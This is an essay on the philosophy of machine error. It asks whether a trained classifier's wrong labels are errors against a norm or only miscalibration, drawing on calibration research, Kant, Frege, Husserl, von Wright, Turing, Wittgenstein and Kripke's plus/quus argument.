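# Whether a trained model's outputs can be errors, or only miscalibrated

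## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A trained model, or learned system, is a computer program whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical parameters to data, not from rules a programmer wrote by hand. Trained models sort photographs, estimate house prices and write text, and some of their outputs disagree with the facts. Engineers call such outputs errors or mistakes, but the word raises a philosophical difficulty. A norm, such as a speed limit or a rule of addition, stays in force when someone breaks it, and the breach counts against the driver or the pupil. A statement of causal law, however, has to change when events go against it. This contrast has a long history and some known limits. It is not obvious which pattern a trained model fits. Its output may be a mistake in the full sense, or observers may only be able to report that the model's confidence does not match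 the facts.

An image classifier is a program that assigns each photograph one label from a fixed list. Suppose one labels a photograph of a dog "cat" with a confidence of 0.9. Across 100 photographs for which it reports that confidence, including this one, 90 of its labels are right. Its confidence matches how often it is right, so engineers would call it calibrated on these photographs. The other ten labels are still false, and the question is what, if anything, makes them errors.

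### Training and use

To make such a classifier, developers collect photographs and attach a target to each, the label they want for it. A training algorithm feeds the photographs through the model, compares each output with its target and computes a loss, a number that grows with the distance between the two. It then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this process many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, describes this step in everyday words as adjusting the strength of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes.

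The training algorithm responds to loss, which the word "mistakes" describes only loosely. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a toy table of a classifier's probabilities for pictures of cats, dogs and toads. For one dog, the classifier puts a probability of 0.92 on "toad" and 0.04 on "dog"; for another, it puts 0.64 on "dog". A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the target, which is about 3.2 for the first dog and 0.45 for the second. Because the second dog has a loss even though its label is correct, the algorithm keeps adjusting parameters in response to pictures that the model already labels correctly. Campolo (2025), comparing conceptions of error in statistics and computing, describes machine learning as a field that uses errors to refine desired behaviours. When the model's output and the target disagree, training changes the parameters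 and keeps the target fixed by stipulation.

When the trained classifier is used, which engineers call inference, its parameters no longer change. It takes a new photograph and outputs a label, but the photograph comes with no target, and the program doesn't compare the label with anything. For "cat" to count against the classifier, someone has to look at the picture and apply a standard, such as that the label should name the animal shown.

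### Probabilities and answers

It also matters which output the critic means. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a network shown a picture of an umbrella outputs the label "umbrella" with a probability, and also assigns a probability to every other label from its training. In the dog's case, the label "cat" is an answer, and looking at the dog is enough to show that it is false. The dog does not refute the probability of 0.9, because that leaves 0.1 for all the other labels. Only a series of cases can provide evidence against it. A critic who takes the probability to be the real output will find nothing wrong in the ten mislabeled photographs, since ten wrong labels in a hundred are what one should expect at 0.9.

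*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that users of classifiers commonly decide on the predicted label alone, ignoring the probability. Somebody has then judged that the probability was high enough to act on, and the data do not contain that judgment. According to a 2021 article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, how high the probability must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Telling a patient with cancer that she is healthy is much worse than telling a healthy patient that she has cancer, so a doctor may accept a lower probability for "cancer" than for "no cancer". If a classifier always outputs its most probable label, whatever is at stake, its makers chose that rule.

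### Mismatch, error and calibration

A mismatch is any difference between an output and what someone compares it with, whichever of the two is at fault. An output is an error if it fails a standard that applies to it and the failure is no reason to withdraw the standard.

A model's output can differ from the recorded label without being a mistake. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one of the best models of the time made on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to test classifiers. In 298 cases, their panel of five decided that the model's label was correct, that the case was unclear, or that the recorded label was itself wrong or problematic. For example, the model output "fly" for a picture labelled "bee"; the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. The panel rated about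 40 per cent of the remaining 378 mistakes as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understands the labels, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough.

Unlike scientists who revise a law when a contrary case comes up, the reviewers mostly kept their standard, that a label should name something in the picture, and used it to correct recorded labels such as "bee". They did change the standard itself when they merged a few labels that overlapped too much to tell apart, such as "missile" and "projectile missile". In other cases there may be no single right label. Pavlovic notes that the people who label pictures can disagree with good reason and without any prospect of settling it, and that some researchers therefore compare a model's probabilities with the spread of human votes.

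A model is calibrated if, over many outputs, its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and miscalibrated if they don't. Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures, each with a top confidence of 0.7. If seven of the labels are right, the classifier is calibrated at that level, and if only four are right, it is miscalibrated there. A fully calibrated classifier is calibrated at every level. Calibration is a property of a group of outputs, so we can't tell from a classifier's miscalibration whether it labeled the dog in the photograph correctly.

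A model can also be calibrated without skill. In another of Pavlovic's examples, a model is shown seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its measured calibration error is zero, though its output doesn't depend on the input. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) calls calibration "essentially orthogonal" to accuracy. A classifier can also have the highest accuracy possible for its task and still be arbitrarily badly calibrated, if it puts all its probability on one label each time.

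### Three questions and two answers

Asking whether the label "cat" is a mistake raises three questions. Does the output fall short of some standard? Is that standard external, set by the system's makers, users or critics, or is it the system's own, binding it because of what it is, does or commits itself to? And does the shortfall violate an "ought" that binds the system itself?

Answering "yes" to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A kitchen thermometer that reads three degrees high falls short of its manufacturer's standard, but nobody thinks it did something it ought not to have done. A heart that pumps too weakly is a harder case. Pumping seems to be part of what a heart is, so the standard looks like the heart's own, yet nobody reproaches the heart. A bookkeeper who writes that 7 and 5 make 13 fails her employer's standard and also her own, because she was trying to add,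 and she ought to have taken more care. Labelling a dog "cat" falls short of a standard at least as the thermometer's reading does, provided the label is meant to name the animal. Whether anything makes a trained model more like the bookkeeper is disputed. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), for example, counts invented legal citations as violations but denies that penalising them in training gives a system "normative standing".

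Some would reject even the comparison with the thermometer, because they think nothing went wrong in the classifier. The photograph and the parameters determined its output, and that output was "cat". An observer who expected "dog" had a false theory of the classifier and should correct it, as an astronomer corrects the calculated orbit of a comet that returns late. On this view, the targets used in training don't change this, since they only help explain how the parameters got their values. If the classifier is calibrated and the observer read 0.9 as "right nine times in ten", even the observer's theory needs no correction, because it was true and already allowed for the ten false labels.

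*What Does It Mean When Machine Learning Makes a Mistake?*, an essay by the data scientist Kirmer, comes close to this view for language models, the programs behind chatbots. If a model writes a fluent paragraph about how the moon is made of green cheese, users will see a mistake. Kirmer disagrees, because the developers trained the model to produce text like human text and it did so; Kirmer thinks people should adjust their expectations instead. The essay does not extend this argument to a model that estimates house prices, where developers and users share a clear goal and can measure how close the model came. Kirmer therefore accepts that outputs can fail standards, but disagrees with users about which standard applies. The premise about training may also not hold for current systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes later stages of training in which developers reward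 outputs that people prefer and, for tasks such as mathematics and code, outputs that are factually correct. The green-cheese paragraph probably fails to meet a goal of that sort.

On the opposing answer, the label "cat" applied to a dog is false, however the model came to produce it. The ninety true labels have the same kind of causes, so if a complete causal history kept an output from being incorrect, it would also keep those ninety from being correct. It would also clear the bookkeeper, whose slip presumably has causes in her brain. On this view, a failure can be an error even if it was unavoidable. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) imagines an algorithm that has to label photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays. Because birthdays are effectively random, the algorithm would get some wrong however advanced it was, and the post calls these wrong answers errors.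 For questions with one right answer, the post sorts a model's responses into accurate ones, errors and abstentions, without considering how they came about, and ranks errors below abstentions.

These answers conflict less than their defenders might think, since someone can accept the whole causal story and also accept that the label is false. The harder questions are what entitles anyone to call the output false, and then whether a false output is an error. If clouds happened to form the letters C-A-T above a dog, they would not have mislabelled it, because nothing makes them a label for the dog. Something does make the classifier's output a label. If that is only how people use it, the standard is external and the dog's case is like the thermometer's. If it is something in the classifier's training or workings, the standard may be the system's own. Even then, the "ought" would remain unproved.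 The pets' birthdays suggest one reason for caution, because a label can be false when no system could have done better, but it is much less clear that anything ought to do what it cannot.

### What depends on the answer

The choice affects who gets the blame. If Kirmer is right about the green cheese, users expected too much and data scientists failed to tell them what the models are for. If the output is an error by an external standard, criticism moves to the people who built or deployed the system, though they are not always to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs write about "strange" errors, in which a change to the input that people would not notice, or would think irrelevant, produces a wildly wrong output. In a famous case, a network classified a doctored photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99 per cent probability. They argue that nobody can anticipate what such errors will be like,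 so engineers are not culpable for them as they are for errors a thorough analysis would have revealed. Some harm will therefore need compensation even though nobody is culpable. They never consider blaming the network itself. They also object to judging a system by its error counts alone. The ten false labels in a hundred might be ten small dogs labelled "cat" or ten umbrellas labelled "cat". The classifier is equally calibrated in both cases, but anyone relying on it would want to know which kind of error it makes.

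Miscalibration and error also call for different repairs. Suppose a classifier reports 0.9 confidence in each of 100 labels, and only 70 are right. If miscalibration is the only defect, engineers can fix it by reporting 0.7 instead. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* describes an established method of this kind, which replaces a trained classifier's confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence level. This can leave the 30 false labels unchanged, so anyone who regards them as errors will want further training or better data, or at least a rule for withholding the answer.

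Sometimes the test itself needs repair. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the page for the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark in June 2026 and removed another 12. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, are broken. When a model fails a broken task, its output is a mismatch but may not be an error.

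The choice also limits what one can say about the model's abilities. The research paper that OpenAI's post announces, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, classifies "There are 2 D's in LADDER" as valid and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" as an error. Someone who holds that a model counts letters has to call the sentence about SPELL a miscount. Someone who holds that it only produces likely strings of text avoids this, but then the sentence about LADDER is not a count either, only a string that happens to be true. "Knows" raises a similar problem. OpenAI writes that a small model which "knows no Māori" can simply reply that it does not know, whereas a model that knows some has to determine its confidence. This assumes a difference between what a model knows and what it merely outputs, which a table of confidences and frequencies does not supply. Saying that a system "adds" is a still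 stronger claim, because it implies what the system should output for sums that nobody has tried, including those for which it will output something else.

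## Norms and natural laws, from Kant to von Wright

The difference between what a system will output and what it should output is one case of an older distinction, between laws that describe events and laws that people can break. English uses the word "law" for both. According to Chalmers, a philosopher of science, Robert Boyle saw a difficulty with this shared usage in the seventeenth century. Citizens can obey or break a law because they understand it and know what follows if they break it. Matter understands nothing, so it is unclear how a stone could obey a law. The natural reply is that stones obey laws only figuratively, but this implies that they can't disobey them either. A stone that behaves in a way a physicist didn't expect has therefore made no error.

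### Kant on two kinds of law

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), distinguishes physics, which deals with laws by which everything happens, from ethics, which deals with laws by which everything ought to happen. He adds that ethics must also consider the conditions under which what ought to happen often does not. If planets often failed to move as a law of motion implied, physicists would suspect the law. But Kant thinks the command not to lie keeps its full authority even when people lie, because it is grounded in reason and not in experience. He writes that a precept that rests even partly on experience may be a practical rule, but never a moral law.

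Kant also restricts "ought" to beings that can both grasp a law and fail to follow it. In the passage reprinted as *On Moral Principles*, he writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of laws, which is what he means by having a will. A woman who keeps a promise because promises ought to be kept acts on her conception of a law, whereas a falling stone merely conforms to one. Kant holds that "ought" would not apply to a being whose reason infallibly determined its actions, because that being would never fall short. A classifier's outputs can differ from a standard, but the contrast between two kinds of law does not settle whether a classifier could act on a conception of that standard.

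### Logic and the calculating machine

In the nineteenth century, some philosophers treated the laws of logic as laws of how people think, a view its critics called psychologism. John Stuart Mill at times regarded the principle of non-contradiction as a generalisation from experience that began with the observation that belief and disbelief exclude each other. If he was right, logicians describe minds much as astronomers describe planets, and people who thought differently would need a different logic.

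The German logician Gottlob Frege attacked this view in the foreword to his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007), his main charge was that psychological logicians confused being true with being taken to be true. Psychologists can discover the conditions under which people accept an inference, but this doesn't settle whether the inference is valid. Frege's opponent Benno Erdmann had suggested that the laws of logic might be necessary only for the human species. Frege considered creatures who deny those laws. Erdmann could record that the creatures had other laws, but Frege replied that we would think the creatures insane. We would keep our laws and conclude that the creatures reasoned wrongly.

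One might object that the creatures could think the same of us. Frege conceded that logic cannot justify its own most basic laws. But he denied that human nature could justify them instead, because explaining why we cannot help accepting a law is psychology, not logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading Frege as putting psychology on the side of "is" and logic on the side of "ought". For Frege, the laws of logic are themselves primarily descriptive, and they describe truth. Any true law, including one of geometry or physics, can then serve as a prescription to think in accordance with it. A description can therefore be a standard without being an order. In the case of the dog that a classifier labelled "cat", the description "The animal in the picture is a dog" counts against the label, even though it commands nobody to do anything.

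Edmund Husserl carried the attack further in the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900). He too held that normative disciplines rest on theoretical ones, as Rosado Haddock notes in *The Structure of Husserl's Prolegomena*. One of his illustrations is a calculating machine. Its maker has arranged the parts so that the results agree with arithmetic, but we explain its movements by the laws of mechanics, not those of arithmetic. Suppose that a tooth on one wheel wears down and the machine shows 13 for 7 plus 5. An engineer can explain the 13 as completely as the 12 it showed yesterday, and neither mechanics nor arithmetic needs correcting. The result no longer agrees with the sum, but nothing in mechanics makes that a fault. Even Theodor Lipps, who considered logic a branch of psychology, accepted that psychology has to explain knowledge and error in the same way.

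Husserl added that the machine understands neither itself nor the meaning of its results, and that human thinking might work similarly, with natural laws producing thoughts and logical laws used to assess them. His point therefore doesn't depend on the machine being simple, and it also applies to the far longer calculations inside a trained model. (Saul Kripke later used the same gap, between what someone would answer and what she should answer, to argue against the idea that dispositions fix what a person means.) But in Husserl's example the standard comes from outside the machine. The result 13 is wrong because people built the machine to do sums and use it for them.

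### Which side people correct

Karl Popper distinguished sharply between norms and natural laws in chapter 5 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that early societies did not distinguish the penalty for breaking a taboo from unpleasant experiences with natural causes, and that people learned to do so only slowly. For Popper, a natural law is a strict regularity, so an apparent exception shows that the supposed law was a false hypothesis. People can break, enforce or change a norm, but they can neither break nor enforce a natural law. He noted that a rule nobody could break would be pointless. It makes sense to tell someone not to spend more money than she owns, but not to tell her not to take more money out of her purse than it contains.

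In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who buys what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man has "butter" on his list but comes home with margarine. He has made a mistake in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change it. Even if the list and the record contain exactly the same words, people use them differently, judging the purchases by the list and the record by the purchases.

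The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright writes in *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963), that if a law of nature and the course of events disagree, "it is the description and not the course of nature that must be corrected". He calls this account of laws of nature superficial but basically correct. The laws of a state, by contrast, have no truth-value, and when people disobey them the authority first tries to correct the people. Von Wright also thought that some norms are not commands. The rules of chess, for example, determine which moves are correct, without describing how people play or ordering anyone to play.

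### The argument in steps

The contrast yields an argument about trained models, which runs as follows.

1. A statement of causal law describes what happens. If an event conflicts with it, the fault lies in the statement, and its defenders have to correct or withdraw it.
2. A norm concerns what ought to happen. If an act or a result conflicts with it, the norm can stay in force, and the conflict counts against the act or the result.
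3. To call an output an error is to treat it as norms allow, by finding fault with the output and keeping the standard.
4. A complete causal account of a trained model, from its data to the calculations that produced a given output, consists of descriptions and statements of causal law.
5. Therefore no such account, taken by itself, makes an output an error. Anyone who calls it one also relies on a norm.

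Some people want to conclude that a trained model's outputs are never errors and can only be miscalibrated. That requires a further premise, that no norm applies to the outputs, which the five steps don't supply. An engineer's account of the worn wheel also leaves out arithmetic, yet 13 is still the wrong answer. The fourth step can also be challenged, since some theories of function try to find a standard within a causal history. The first two steps have a more immediate problem, because scientists often keep a law when an event goes against it, and communities sometimes give up a norm because too few people follow it.

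### Laws that survive exceptions

*Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (Lange 1993) begins with a heated metal bar. According to the law of thermal expansion, a bar of length L₀ whose temperature changes by ΔT changes in length by ΔL = k × L₀ × ΔT, where k is a constant for the metal. For steel k is about 0.000012 per degree, so a two-metre bar heated by 50 degrees should grow by about 1.2 millimetres. It will grow less if someone is hammering one end inward. Physicists don't withdraw the law because of such cases. They seem to treat it like a speed limit, which stays in force when a driver breaks it.

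Carl Hempel, whose work Lange is answering, saw a dilemma here. The law is false without a proviso about hammering, but there are indefinitely many such provisos, and a physicist who covers them all with "if nothing interferes" seems to claim only that the law holds when it holds. Lange replies that the phrase has a definite content because researchers share an understanding of what counts as interference. He contrasts them with fortune tellers who explain away each failed prediction by a clause they forgot to mention, and with a man who claims he can run a four-minute mile and adds an exception after every failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". Unlike the runner, physicists have committed themselves to something, because they agree beforehand on which results would count against them.

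Lange then supposes that the hammering is so light that it changes the bar's length by less than an investigator cares about. The formula is now false of the bar's actual length, but she may still properly use it for her prediction. Lange infers that a law-statement concerns which claims people ought to use, in which circumstances, to justify other claims, rather than a regularity in bars. On this account laws of nature themselves have a normative element, which threatens the whole contrast between norms and natural laws.

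Even so, the norm that Lange finds in the law of thermal expansion applies to people who make predictions about bars, not to the bars themselves. A physicist who predicts an expansion of 1.2 millimetres while she watches someone hammer hard on the end of the bar has reasoned badly, but the bar's actual expansion is not a mistake.

Kistler (2020), in *Laws, Exceptions and Dispositions*, keeps laws universal in a different way. He lists seven generalisations with exceptions, from economics to physics. One is that a massive body accelerates towards another, although a helium balloon rises. Kistler separates a law from its application. The law of gravitation links mass and distance to a force, and the balloon is always subject to that force. It rises because other forces also act on it. For Kistler, an exception is a case in which a disposition that the law confers doesn't show itself in the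 usual way. A balloon that had mass but no gravitational force acting on it would refute the law.

Critics object that the qualification "unless something interferes" has only moved from the law to the disposition. Kistler accepts that the scientific difficulty remains but denies that philosophy ought to remove it. Some limit on which exceptions can be excused does seem necessary. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that a law with exceptions has content if an independent factor explains each exception. John Earman and John Roberts pointed out that "spherical objects conduct electricity" would then count as a law, since there is always some independent reason why a given sphere doesn't. Whichever account is right, physicists who see a balloon rise may have to correct or complete the law or their list of the forces at work, but they never correct the balloon's behavior to fit the law.

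### Frequencies, and norms that change

A single counter-case doesn't refute a statistical law. By Mendel's law of segregation, which is on Kistler's list, each of a pair of gene variants occurs in half of an organism's reproductive cells. Finding the first variant in one cell, or in three in a row, isn't good reason to doubt the law. If 70 cells in a random sample of 100 carried the first variant, biologists would have good reason to doubt it, because a true frequency of one half would produce 70 or more only about four times in 100,000 samples. They would probably look for meiotic drive, a process by which some genes get into more than their share of reproductive cells. The classifier's confidence of 0.9 can likewise be tested against the results of many cases.

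The fact that a regularity survives single exceptions therefore doesn't show that it is a norm. Von Wright makes this point about customs. He reports that guests in his country thank their hosts after a meal, and that people disapprove of a member of the community who doesn't. An anthropologist could record the habit as a frequency, and von Wright sees no objection to calling some statistical regularities laws of nature. But he thinks the custom differs from these laws because a person can break it, while the course of nature cannot break even its statistical laws. If half the guests stopped saying thank you, the anthropologist's figure would be out of date at once, though the other guests might go on disapproving for years.

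They might not go on for ever, and this is a difficulty for the step about norms. Von Wright observes that authorities sometimes alter laws to suit what people can or will do, and that the rules of grammar are constantly growing. English speakers once had to use "thou" for one person in familiar speech. So many of them said "you" that "you" became correct. In such a case repeated mismatches do lead to a change in the norm. (Whether regularities in the text that language models produce could turn into norms of usage in this way is part of a recent debate.)

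A change of this kind differs from a refutation. When astronomers correct a comet's calculated orbit, they conclude that the old figures were wrong all along. When a government raises a speed limit from 50 to 60, someone who drove at 55 before the change still broke the limit. Likewise, the later shift to "you" doesn't make "thou" bad English in 1500. Departures from a norm can give people a reason to replace it, or cause them to, but they don't show that it was false.

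So people revise both natural laws and norms, and they excuse single cases under both. The two still differ in what a mismatch counts against. When people use a statement to describe events, a mismatch counts against the statement or something else they assumed about the case. When they use it as a norm, a mismatch counts against the action or output, as long as the norm is in force.

### One output, three comparisons

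Given the dog's photograph again, the classifier outputs "cat". Someone might think this output conflicts with at least three things.

| What people compare | In the dog's case | What they revise | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as a summary of its data, with a new case | Parameters that fit earlier photographs lead to "cat" for a dog | The model, by further training | The fact that the animal is a dog |
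| A researcher's description with the model's behaviour | "This model labels dogs 'dog'" | The description | The output, as evidence |
| The output with a standard | The label should name the animal shown | The output, or the model behind it | The standard |

Whether new cases can count against a statistical summary depends on how the summary is used. If a developer fits a line to the prices of 500 houses only to summarise those sales, the price of the next house can't make it a bad summary of them. If she uses the line to estimate what other houses will fetch, sales that fall far from it do count against it, and she will fit it again. The line then has the same role as a law-statement or a detective's record, which people correct when the facts go against it. So the fact that a trained model is a statistical summary doesn't show that it cannot be mistaken, though people sometimes argue that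 it does. If calling the model a summary means that it, or someone using it, makes a claim about new cases, then the model is open to correction. If it means only that the parameters fit the old photographs, it doesn't settle whether the model was mistaken about the dog.

A researcher who studies the classifier treats it as Boyle's contemporaries treated matter. If she has written that it labels dogs "dog", she has to withdraw or qualify that claim after this photograph, perhaps by noting that small dogs on sofas often come out as "cat". She might also find that the file was damaged and keep her description with a proviso, as physicists do for the hammered bar. Either way, she does not ask the developers to change the model so that her description becomes true. For her purposes the output cannot be wrong, because it is the evidence. People have this comparison in mind when they hold that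 nothing went wrong in the classifier and that only the observer's theory was false.

A user who wants her photographs sorted compares the output with the rule that a label should name the animal. When a label breaks the rule, she keeps the rule and corrects the label by hand or complains to the developers. She can do this while accepting the researcher's whole report, because the report is meant to describe the output accurately, whereas she is judging whether the output meets a standard. The reviewers of ImageNet did change their standard when they merged overlapping labels, but one model's poor score would not have been a reason to do so.

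### Whether a standard applies

The contrast explains what it would be for "cat" to be an error, but it doesn't show that any standard applies to the label. Someone could decide that a certain river ought to flood by the first of May and hold to this through ten dry springs, but the river would still have made no mistake. Lange's fortune tellers also keep their claims whatever happens. When people hold on to a sentence, this shows how they are using it, but they may not be justified in using it that way.

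In *The Analysis of Norms*, a later chapter of the same book, von Wright gives a prescription six components, including an authority who issues it and a subject who is told to follow it. The subject must be an agent capable of human action. On this analysis, a firm that orders every label to name the animal shown has given an order to its engineers, and a separate argument would have to show that the classifier could receive one. It is not enough to suppose that the classifier gives itself the order, because von Wright thinks that even people command themselves only in a secondary sense.

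Other norms in von Wright's scheme need no such subject. When we say that watches and hammers ought to have certain properties, we mean the properties of a good watch or hammer. In the same sense, a good pet classifier labels dogs "dog". Von Wright leaves open whether such remarks express norms or only state what an object must be like to serve some purpose. He regards "if the house is to be made habitable it ought to be heated" as purely descriptive, because it is true or false whether or not anyone wants to live there. On that reading, "the classifier ought to output 'dog'" combines a fact about means with a goal that its users have. The wrong label then falls short of an external standard, as the thermometer's reading does, but the classifier itself is not subject to any "ought".

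The rules of a game apply to whoever is playing it, but they don't determine whether someone who breaks them is playing incorrectly or isn't playing, because they remain in force either way. Von Wright writes that we can describe a person who breaks the rules of chess in either of these ways. We say she plays incorrectly if she wanted to follow the rules and misunderstood them, or if she was trying to cheat. We say she isn't playing chess if she didn't care about the rules. The same two descriptions are available for a program that moves a rook diagonally, but it isn't clear what in the program would take the place of her wanting or not caring.

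## Whether a machine can break a rule: Turing, Wittgenstein and Kripke

A chess program that moves a rook diagonally may have faulty hardware, or it may be doing exactly what its programmer wrote. Alan Turing distinguished these cases in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in a reply to critics who held that machines cannot make mistakes. The paper proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. As Turing understood his critics, they expected the interrogator to identify the machine by setting a few sums, because it would never get one wrong.

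Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would give some wrong sums on purpose. A sample dialogue earlier in the paper may contain an example. When the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on this, so the slip may be his own. If he planned it, the wrong sum is good play, and critics have to choose whether to judge it by arithmetic or by the game before they can call it a mistake.

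### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing thought that the critics had also confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and by definition free of them. Turing accepted that machines never make mistakes in that sense. An error of conclusion is a false proposition in the machine's output, and it can arise only if the output signals have some meaning. A machine in perfect order might repeatedly type "0 = 1", which is false when read as an equation but neither true nor false as a pattern of ink.

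Turing's "less perverse" example is a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, which means generalising from past cases. He counts a burnt child avoiding the fire as induction too. Induction from too few cases can go wrong, as when English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A machine that used induction would sometimes reach false conclusions even when all its parts worked. The classifier that labels a dog "cat" seems to be such a machine, because it extends a pattern found in labelled photographs to a new photograph. If nothing went wrong inside it, that may rule out an error of functioning, but not an error of conclusion.

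Both kinds of error depend on more than the machine's movements. An error of conclusion requires the output to have a meaning, and Turing doesn't explain who or what supplies it. A machine can only make an error of functioning relative to a design, and it can be unclear what the design is. Palmeiro (2021), in *What can Philosophy say, in principle, about Computers?*, recounts that the instruction tables in Turing's own 1936–37 paper on computation contained errors, which Emil Post and Donald Davies later corrected. Davies remembered that Turing was very annoyed and insisted that the thing was right in principle. A machine that followed the printed tables exactly would not have done what Turing wanted. To decide whether it had malfunctioned, an engineer would first have to decide whether its design was the printed tables or what Turing intended.

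### The machine as a symbol

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that people easily confuse a machine's design with the machine itself. Gandon quotes the opening of section 193 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) in discussing kinematics, the study of motion. Wittgenstein writes there that if we know a machine, its movements seem completely determined in advance, as if the parts could not move in any other way. We talk as though we had forgotten that they might bend, break off or melt.

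Often this does no harm, because we are using the machine, or a drawing of it, as a symbol of a particular movement. Suppose a teacher draws a gear wheel with 20 teeth that meshes with one of 40, and expects her pupils to work out that the larger wheel turns once for every two turns of the smaller. Real wheels turn like this only while their teeth hold. If a tooth snaps, the teacher doesn't correct the drawing, because she is using it as the standard for judging the wheels. The confusion begins when someone supposes that the real wheels contain all their future movements in the way the drawing does.

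People who have learned a rule can seem to contain its future applications in the same way. Lane's *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* retells another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which a pupil learns to count by twos and does well until about the five-hundredth step. Then he writes 998, 1000, 1004, 1008. When his teacher objects, he is bewildered, because he thought he was going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both "add two" and "add two up to 1000 and four afterwards", so Wittgenstein asks what makes 1002 the right continuation.

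### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which he offered as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. The exact figure doesn't matter, since anyone's past sums have some upper limit. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a different function, called quus:

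x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

By this definition 20 quus 30 is 50, the same as the sum, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every answer she has ever given agrees with both functions.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes this arithmetical correctness from meta-linguistic correctness, which depends on what the woman meant by her words. The sceptic also grants her a perfect memory and full access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, then asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. If none does, neither 125 nor 5 accords with what she meant. The same argument applies to the present and to other words, which leads to the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this "insane and intolerable", but thought the challenge still needed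 an answer.

The woman may protest that she learned a general rule: count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count", a word she has also used only finitely many times. She might have meant an operation that gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, and otherwise matches ordinary counting. Any further rule she uses to explain the first will consist of words open to the same question.

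### Three objections to dispositions

A natural response is to consider what the woman would do, as well as what she has done. Just as salt is soluble before anyone puts it in water, she may have been disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. On a dispositional theory, she means plus by "+" because she is disposed to answer questions of the form "x + y" with the sum. Kripke raises three objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the problems of finitude, error and normativity.

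Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but the woman's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had heard them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for such numbers, and her dispositions then fit both functions. Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions are unlimited too. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would break there with its present physical structure, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion with the brain she has.

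Turing described machines to which engineers could add storage as required, but this doesn't settle whether a given machine was adding before it was extended. Engineers could extend it in many ways, for example so that it added numbers too long for its original storage, or so that it printed 5 for them. If they choose the first extension because it continues addition, they have already assumed that the machine was adding.

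The problem of error concerns people who are disposed to get sums wrong. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry. To add 19 and 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8 of 18, drops the 1, then adds 1 and 1 and gets 28. We want to call this a mistake, but if his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he means a function that gives 28 here, and his answer is correct. The theory was supposed to explain what makes answers right or wrong, yet it seems to imply that Smith can't be wrong.

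Kripke's remaining objection would apply even to someone with an infinite and flawless set of dispositions. A theory of dispositions describes how the woman will answer. Kripke thinks that meaning plus has a different relation to her answer, namely that she should say 125 if she intends to accord with what she meant. In his words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Lane thinks that a dispositionalist has an obvious reply, because people who want to communicate have a practical reason to use words consistently. That reply gives the woman a reason to keep answering as she has been answering, though it doesn't explain why Smith should change. (Philosophers disagree over whether correct use implies any "ought" at all.)

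### Which program a machine embodies

Kripke also considers someone who tries to give her meaning a basis outside her fallible mind by pointing to a machine and declaring that by "+" she means whatever function it computes. But "machine" may refer to a program or to a physical object. If she means the program, the sceptic can ask how she interprets its symbols. If she means the object, its actual output can't define addition, because it has only finitely many parts and can break down. She has to exclude whatever it prints after a breakdown.

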